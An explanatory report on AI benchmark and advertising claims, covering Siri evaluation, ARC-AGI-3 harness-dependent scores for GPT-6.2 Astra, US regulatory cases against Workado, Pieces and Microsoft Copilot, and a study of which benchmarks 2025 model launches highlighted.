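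Preference tests also reveal little about whether Siri completes a task. If a user asks Siri to send Saturday's photos to their sister, a grader who compares two written responses might prefer the friendlier one even if the photos went to the wrong person. To complete the task, Siri has to understand the request, find the right photos, identify the sister among the contacts, open the right app and send the message. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 77% of the time.

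Apple provides the least evidence for the model most relevant to such tasks. It says its most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding uses, including "agentic tool use", in which a model operates other software. The post reports only relative improvements for this model over AFM 3 Cloud, the cloud model in the preference tests: roughly 10% in satisfaction with text, 14% with images and 14% in math. The post gives no figure for tool use.

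### "Up to 30 percent faster"

Apple also presents numbers to general audiences, such as a keynote claim that apps open "up to 30 percent faster". Customers can check this figure with a stopwatch, unlike a preference score. But "up to" makes it a maximum, so the claim would be true even if only one app out of twenty opened 30% faster and the other nineteen did not change. The average improvement would then be 1.5%.

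"30 percent faster" is also ambiguous. An app that used to open in one second might now take 0.70 seconds if the phrase means 30 percent less time, or 0.77 seconds if it means 30 percent more speed. A developer would want to know which apps Apple timed, on which phone, and the typical result.

The preference scores are better evidence in one respect, because they cover every prompt in the test, including those the new model lost, whereas an "up to" figure covers only the best case.

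Press coverage of the settlement also cited a maximum figure. In August 2026, MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported that eligible users could receive up to $95. That was accurate, but the judge had noted a month earlier that payments were unlikely to come close to that amount.

### The case for judging Siri by use

Apple has a good argument for not relying on public benchmarks. Its on-device model helps with tasks such as summarizing text and extracting information, and Apple tells developers that the model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". A low MMLU score matters little for a feature that shortens an email. Apple also adds small, specially trained components called adapters to the base model for particular features, so a benchmark of the base model does not test the features customers use.

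One Apple feature creates a calendar event from a photo of a flyer. According to the 2025 report, Apple evaluated it by collecting photos of flyers taken from different angles and in different surroundings, then checking whether the model extracted the right details, such as the date and place. This has much better construct validity than a general knowledge test because it measures the task the feature performs. However, the report does not include the result.

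Apple also had a test of skills closer to Siri's. Its researchers had developed ToolSandbox, which measures how well a model uses software tools during a conversation. The 2025 report appears to mention it once, as "Agent Sandbox", to say that a better selection of training prompts raised a model's performance by 10%. It gives neither the score nor a comparison with any rival. The argument for judging features by use would be much stronger if Apple published its own results from doing so.

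Without such results, developers have to try the features themselves or rely on hands-on reviews. Reviewers choose their own requests, and the contents of a phone affect the outcome, so two people can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same software. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a reviewer makes 50 varied requests and Siri completes 40, the measured success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A tester would need roughly 900 requests before an update and 900 after it to detect a rise from 80% to 85%.

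## GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also tested o3, runs many companies' models on the same games in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and publishes the conditions. In November 2026 it gave OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in its standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, so Astra ranks above it only if Astra's score from the adapted setup is used.

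### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games. At each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet helps little.

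The score rewards efficiency as well as success. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level earns

level score = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the human earns only a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels in the same game. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a model that matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

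A score of 70.3% could therefore mean that the model completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline, or that it matched the baseline in about 70% of the games and failed the rest completely, so the score alone doesn't show what share of the games it solved. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the foundation has observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

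The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How ARC Prize verifies a result

The foundation runs the tests itself, on 55 "semi-private" games that it has not published. It sends them to the model through the company's API, and the company has agreed not to keep the data. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it uses a single run, calculates costs at retail prices and publishes replays of the games. It discloses that AI companies are among its donors and says that sponsors have no influence over tests and no special access to the hidden games.

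The policy describes two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long session. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

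### Who leads in November 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard scores. He quoted ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gave Anthropic's result in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the standard harness | 70.3% | 79% | Anthropic, by 8.7 points |
| Astra with its adapter, Fable without one | 100% | 79% | OpenAI, by 21 points |

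Only the first row is a like-for-like comparison. To compare the companies' best setups, a reader would need a score for Fable 5.2 with an adapter built around Anthropic's features. Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026), a headline on a news aggregator, suggests that a Claude model can also get close to 100% with the right software. This is weak evidence, because anyone can tune a harness to the public games. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

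The lead of Anthropic's Fable in the first row is also uncertain. With only 55 games, the standard error would be about 6.2 points for Astra and 5.5 for Fable in the extreme case where every game scores either 0 or 100%. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the 95% interval for Fable's lead runs from about −3 to +20 points. Partial scores would narrow this interval, but variation between runs would widen it. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of games.

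Other tests tend to favor Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, although Astra leads in robotics and in building 3D experiences.

The 100% was the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached 99.9% with the adapter in September. The difference is about a twentieth of one game. The 7.6-point gain in the standard harness, from 62.7% to 70.3%, is better evidence of progress.

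### How ARC Prize came to report two scores

The foundation originally opposed such adaptations. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness (added tools or strategies). Every model got the same five-sentence prompt. The foundation had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built, but 0% on another game with or without it. The foundation concluded that a specially built harness reflects its designers' ideas about particular games, and that the gains do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

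OpenAI raised a different objection in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model, had an official score of 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Preserving the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and neither gives the model any advice about the games.

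François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every API customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This distinction is sensible because customers are buying a memory feature that helps with any long task, not a list of tips for grid puzzles.

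OpenAI had less support for its claim to have beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.2%. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, and Sol's two scores in the official harness, 13.3% and 7.8%, show that results on those games do not match leaderboard scores. Even the foundation has been inconsistent about the difference, calling the public games easier than the semi-private ones in its technical paper but harder in its later testing policy.

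### How each side presented the scores

At the September launch, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the adapter in that passage. Its chart showed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, the score from the standard harness. A Hacker News user quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the software it had used for Astra. By that estimate, Astra's lead over Sol was about 70 points under similar conditions, compared with 92 points in the chart.

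OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also linked the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman ended a press briefing with the quoted phrase. The foundation made no such claim, even about the 99.9% score. It praised the result as a major advance but noted that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

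ARC Prize announced its standard score of 63% first, followed by "99% via a new provider adapter harness", in a post on X reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). In the next line, it said that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of levels, but did not add that this result also came from the adapter.

Press coverage varied just as much. Buntz led with the 62.7% and put the adapter in the second half of the headline. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstated the harness's role, since Sol would also have come close to 100% if the harness alone had produced the score. For the November model, the headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gave the 100% as the only score and mentioned complaints from users. Faisal (2026) said near the top of *ARC Prize 2026* that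 the model had needed a special test setup.

OpenAI had shifted its emphasis by then. The section headings in its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) cover professional work, computer use, code, cybersecurity, safety and price.

### How a harness changes a score

Memory is the main difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. For example, a model might infer on its tenth move that a blue block opens a door. If the harness deletes the model's reasoning, the model can use this fact later only if it wrote it in its visible reply or can infer it again from the record of moves. Models differ in how well they take notes, so the standard harness partly measures note-taking.

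Context handling matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The official software that OpenAI examined in July dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit. In a longer game, the software would drop the record of the model's first experiments, while compaction would keep a summary of them.

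ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Such programs are especially valuable under the scoring rule, which counts moves in the game but not tool calls or reasoning. If a model simulates a hundred moves in its own program and then plays the best one, only one move counts. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

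A harness may also retry after a failure. In a coding test, it can show the model the error message and let it fix its program. It can also resend a request that failed for technical reasons. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it allowed up to three retries and then counted any remaining technical error as a wrong answer. Some hosts' scores fell substantially because they refused requests or cut answers short. One host did not receive the effort setting correctly, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

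Finally, the harness sets limits on each run. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on scores, because a level completed at that point would score only 4%. Limits on time, memory or output can lower scores more in tests that give full credit for a late solution.

A well-designed harness can make a modest model competitive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open model that scored 75.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules, reusable programs and rejected guesses. Its score is not comparable with Astra's 70.3% because it was designed for this benchmark. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many engineering and training choices.

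### The measured effects

Other studies show how large such effects can be.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, an open OpenAI model | Averages from 74% to 80% |
| Newer OpenAI programming interface | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% |
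| Preserved reasoning and compaction | ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 points |
| Provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games, GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 points |

The first four rows come from Epoch AI, which found that the prompt usually matters little when a modern reasoning model answers simple questions. The prompt matters much more when the model acts as an agent, because each decision affects what the model sees next.

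Even the computer that runs the test can change the result. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks, varying only the machine resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Tight limits sometimes crashed the test environment, and generous ones let the model use approaches that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added only about 1.5 points. A lead of two or three points on a coding leaderboard could therefore come from a difference in machine resources.

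*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on the September model, has a table of every run's cost, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
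| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The effort setting hardly affected scores with the adapter, but without it they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, so a larger budget does not explain their higher scores. Higher effort settings generally cost less, probably because figuring out a game sooner reduces the number of turns.

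The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. GPT-6.2 Astra should be cheaper to run than its predecessor, since Artificial Analysis lists its token prices as at least 20% lower.

All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy. A smaller developer could fairly ask for the same exception, though exceeding the limit does not make the scores wrong.

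### Which score is useful to whom

Consumers want to know how well the finished product works. OpenAI has a good argument that a test for them should include the adapter's features, because ChatGPT also preserves reasoning and summarizes long conversations. But someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would need a score for each product with its own features, and few people use these products to solve unexplained grid puzzles. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers saw the new models get stuck in loops and stop before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle that disagreement.

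Which score is more relevant to an application developer depends on how the application connects to the model. A developer who uses OpenAI's current interface with both settings turned on has a setup close to the adapter. A developer who uses a common interface to switch between several companies' models may lose some of those features and get results closer to the standard score. The gap between the scores shows how much performance can be lost on long tasks through a generic connection. Developers can test both connections on their application's own work.

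Researchers who want to compare models have the strongest reason to prefer the standard harness. If each company supplies its own software, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model, and companies can keep adjusting the software until the score rises. The foundation also argues that a truly general system should cope with a minimal setup. But a common setup can favor one company. A harness that deletes private reasoning puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

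The adapted score would be more useful to a safety researcher who wants to know the most a model can do, since a minimal harness may hide abilities that customers can already use. But Astra's adapted score is already 100%, the maximum. If Fable 5.2 also scored 100% with an adapter, ARC-AGI-3 could no longer show which model was better at these games.

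## Workado, Pieces and Microsoft Copilot: advertised figures under review

Outside testers, journalists and rivals found most of the problems in the launches described so far. In three other cases, a US authority or the advertising industry's own reviewers questioned the evidence behind a company's numbers. Each case concerned what a company promises when it advertises a number and what evidence can support that promise, though none involved a leading AI model or a famous benchmark.

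### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product before publishing it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies the company has good grounds for it, so a company without them misleads its customers even if the claim later proves true. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, but that evidence does not undo the violation.

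If an advertisement mentions its evidence, with a phrase such as "tests prove", the company must have at least the evidence the advertisement claims. Otherwise the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the harm from a false claim, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing, and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. The rule also covers implied claims that are reasonable readings of the advertisement.

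The policy statement sets no minimum sample size or confidence level for numerical claims. The FTC's 2025 *Decision and Order* against Workado defined competent and reliable evidence as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The National Advertising Division (NAD) expects a number to be as specific as the data behind it and the test conditions to match ordinary use. By these standards, a complete record of a properly run test could support "75% on this coding benchmark" but not "fixes 75% of your bugs".

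### Workado's 98% accurate detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a text was written by a person or an AI system. Until June 2024, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on its website, including on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said there that the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model inside the tool or tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI systems that Workado named. The students had also published their test results.

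| Text in the test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts labeled correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic | Share of all texts labeled correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, AI-written only | Share recognized as AI-written | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first result to customers whose texts were more like those in the other two rows. Research abstracts are short, formal and alike in structure. A model trained only on abstracts can learn differences between ChatGPT's writing and human writing that do not exist in blog posts or product descriptions.

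The FTC was also careless with the 53% figure. In its April 2025 press release, it called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and one of its officials said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model labels correctly. On non-academic texts, that share was 74.5%, while 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts detected. If half of the test texts were human-written and both results came from the same run, the model must have labeled about 96% of the human texts correctly, because 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%. It would then have missed almost half of the AI-written texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The 53% was still the relevant figure for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be detected.

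The final order of August 21, 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order includes no fine. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports. Such an order normally lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

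The order also requires Workado to keep records of its tests, including the sources of the test data, the steps taken to keep it separate from the training data, and the reasons it suits the product's expected uses. Workado must also keep any statistical analysis, such as a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often each kind of text received each label. A confusion matrix for non-academic text would have shown the 53.2% figure.

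This comes close to a definition of developer-grade evidence, except that Workado must keep the records for the FTC but need not publish them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said Workado would also have to post a statement about the evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by title. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but it declined, replying that the existing terms were adequate.

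### Pieces and one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the record does not support, such as a mention of a drug the patient never took. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces over this and similar figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Paxton's office called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's product. Paxton did not publish a different rate.

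A year earlier, when it announced its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) had claimed a severe error rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. It did not define "severe" or state how many summaries anyone had checked. Its chief executive said the company was on track for less than one error in a million.

The evidence needed for such a claim is easy to calculate. Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries, and each has the same independent probability *p* of containing a severe error. The probability that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, they need a sample so large that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were *p* or higher:

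(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claimed rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Supporting the 2023 claim of one in 1,000 would have taken only about 3,000.

If the reviewers find one severe error, they need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, or about 630,000 if they find two. A good product can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true rate is one severe error in 200,000 summaries, half the rate Pieces advertised, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 summaries without one.

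The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice half, they have to check twice as many summaries. A mistake in one summary may also reappear in the next summary of the same patient. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each, so 300,000 summaries would provide less information than 300,000 independent cases.

Checking summaries on this scale takes a lot of time. In research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Checking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes per summary it would take 25,000 hours. Software can do some of the screening,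 though the researchers found that Mendel's system tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations. A company that relied on such a system would also have to measure how many severe errors the system missed.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had plenty to check. If the true rate of severe errors was just under one in 100,000, about 54 of those summaries contained them. Pieces may have had good evidence for its figure, but the public could not tell whether it did.

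Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what the performance figures in its marketing mean and how it calculates them. It must also tell hospitals how to use its products and how those products could cause harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* adds that hospital staff must learn how far they can rely on the software. The settlement includes no financial penalty. According to HIPAA Journal, the agreement expires after five years and the parties can rescind it after one.

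Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release, and said it had signed to support developing oversight for clinical AI. It also argued that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by risk. That is a fair point, but the lack of a standard makes a precise advertised rate harder to justify, because a company that defines "severe" for itself can lower its rate by narrowing the definition.

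### Microsoft Copilot and feeling more productive

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that businesses buy as an add-on to Word, Excel and other Microsoft software. According to Microsoft's website, the share of users who "say they are more productive" was 67% over 6 weeks, 70% over 10 weeks and 75% over longer periods. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) traces these figures to a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale.

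The reviewers found that the survey showed perceived productivity, which did not support what they considered an objective claim. People know that Copilot is supposed to save time, so their expectations may influence their answers. Microsoft argued that users must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. The reviewers also decided that the word "say" did not make the claim subjective, because the claim gave exact percentages and time periods. They recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

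That reading is strict, because many people would take "users say" to mean a survey. But the sequence of percentages suggests that Copilot makes people more productive the longer they use it, which the survey cannot establish. Suppose 100 employees start using Copilot and 67 feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it, the share among those who remain is 67 out of 89, or 75%, although nobody has changed their mind or become faster. A company could measure productivity by giving Copilot to a random half of its staff, then comparing how quickly and how well the two groups do similar tasks.

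Microsoft claimed on its website that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, and it projected a return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. During the inquiry, Microsoft removed these claims and two others about saving time, and said it would not use them again, so the NAD never ruled on the evidence for them.

Microsoft did better with its claims about what Copilot can do. The NAD accepted demonstrations of Copilot summarizing documents and drafting new text as support for those claims. But it objected to the suggestion that Copilot worked "seamlessly" everywhere, because the Business Chat version could produce only text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. Microsoft disagreed with the NAD's conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations.

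### Selected scores, footnotes and claims to developers

A company can break these rules with a true number, because the NAD holds companies responsible for every message an advertisement reasonably conveys, even a false one conveyed in literally true words. Workado's 98.3% was a real test result and would have supported a claim about detecting research abstracts written by ChatGPT. Workado got into trouble because it applied the figure to all kinds of text.

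Selective reporting alone is harder to challenge. A company could advertise the three benchmarks on which its model leads, omit twenty on which it trails, and still have evidence for each published score. The reasonable-basis rule does not require it to publish the rest, so a regulator would have to show that the advertisement implied a broader lead. The FTC also asks whether a claim matters to a customer's decision to buy or use the product. A regulator reviewing xAI's chart for Grok 3, which compared majority votes with a rival's single attempt, would need to ask whether viewers took it for a fair comparison.

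The NAD requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous and not to contradict the main claim. A footnote naming the test's settings may pass, but one that reverses the ranking in the chart above it probably would not. In the Copilot case, Microsoft listed limits on document length, such as 80,000 words for a summary, only on support pages that the advertised claims did not link to. The NAD found these disclosures inadequate but let the claims stand because Microsoft's usage data showed that very few people reached the limits. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the 23 coding tasks it left out for GPT-5, at least where no close ranking depended on them.

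Companies have some protection when they address only developers, since the NAD considers how a technical audience would understand a claim. But it has said that "sophisticated developers" are also entitled to accurate information. Microsoft said its customers could question its staff during the roughly nine-month sales process. The NAD replied that such conversations cannot correct a misleading advertisement that has already attracted the customer. It also treated Microsoft's support pages as advertising, because they were part of a website that sold Copilot. A developer post on a site that sells access to a model could count as advertising for the same reason. A research paper with no connection to a sale is less certain to count.

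The Texas attorney general goes further, reading the state's deceptive-practices law as covering any public statement that differs from a company's practices, whether or not it reaches consumers, according to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026). In a November 2025 lawsuit against the game company Roblox, the state cited a blog post from 2009. Under that reading, the state could also sue a company over a system card that differs from its practices.

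### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC continues to bring cases over false claims about AI products. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* lists Workado among several from 2025, including one against Air AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. That total is much smaller than the $250 million Apple agreed to pay in the private lawsuit over Siri. The NAD has also made AI claims a priority, according to Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims*.

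In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI systems' answers. Companies that "alter or steer" these answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government must not become the arbiter of truth and that the agency should focus on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan to the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. The proposal would not change the evidence a company needs for an advertised score.

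Britain and the European Union have similar rules on evidence. The UK advertising code requires companies to hold documentary proof of objective claims before publishing them, and EU law lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating a related issue, whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its models can produce false information.

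## Which benchmarks 139 model launches highlighted in 2025

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, most of which only one developer used. They conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standardized measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their counts show how hard it is to compare models using announcements alone, but are weaker evidence about why companies choose particular benchmarks.

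### How the researchers counted

The 11 developers were Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Baidu, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The researchers read each press release or company blog post and recorded every benchmark by hand. They left out system cards, documentation and research papers because they wanted to know how companies present models to the public. The announcements for 112 of the 139 models included at least one benchmark.

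"Highlighted" is used loosely here, since a score in the last row of a long table counts as much as one at the top of the page. The dataset also contains no scores, so it cannot show whether a company picked the benchmarks on which its model did well.

Developers often release one model in several sizes. The researchers recorded each size separately but merged them for the analysis, so that a model released in eight sizes would count once. They did not merge variants that had their own performance claims, such as Google's Pro and Flash models. The researchers do not say how many announcements remained after merging, but their percentages are consistent with a total of 94.

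They ranked benchmarks by

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

The scoring keeps a developer with many releases from dominating the ranking. A benchmark that one developer highlights in 25 releases scores 5, while one that five developers highlight in 10 releases scores about 7.1.

The researchers also sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as coding or factuality, by what their creators say they measure. One researcher assigned the categories and the other two reviewed them. They acknowledge that independent labeling by several people would have been more reliable.

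### Many benchmarks, few in common

AIME 2025, the mathematics exam from the Grok 3 dispute, ranked first and appeared in 46.8% of the analyzed announcements. GPQA Diamond came second and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, third. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese developers.

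Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in releases from only one developer. Of those, 89 (38.5% of all benchmarks) appeared in a single release, and the other 57 appeared in several. Those 57 can help a reader compare a developer's new model with its old one, but not with a rival's.

These percentages overstate how much the announcements differed, because a test that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. If there were 94 announcements, the frequencies that Baack and colleagues report imply more than 900 benchmark appearances in total. The 89 tests that appeared only once account for less than a tenth of these. An announcement would have included at least about ten benchmarks on average, and fewer than one that appeared nowhere else.

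### One test with several labels

The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of "reasoning". xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba listed it under instructions, "post-training" or "text". Some of the other 46.3% may have had no label, since the dataset allows unlabeled entries.

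A coding contest does require reasoning, so that label is defensible. "Text" is too vague to tell a customer anything.

Relabeling a benchmark may matter less for ranking models than for understanding them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on tests of different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same one. A reader who mistakes a coding test for a reasoning test might therefore still pick the right model. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so the agreement is weaker evidence about how two close rivals would rank.

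The five most popular general-knowledge tests all lean toward science and mathematics, and 74.5% of the announcements included at least one of them. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics. Baack and colleagues note that GPQA's creators built it for research on supervising AI systems whose answers people struggle to check, and argue that a high score may therefore be a sign of a dangerously capable model. That seems overstated, because few readers of a launch page would know why the test exists.

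### Humanity's Last Exam after the disputed answers

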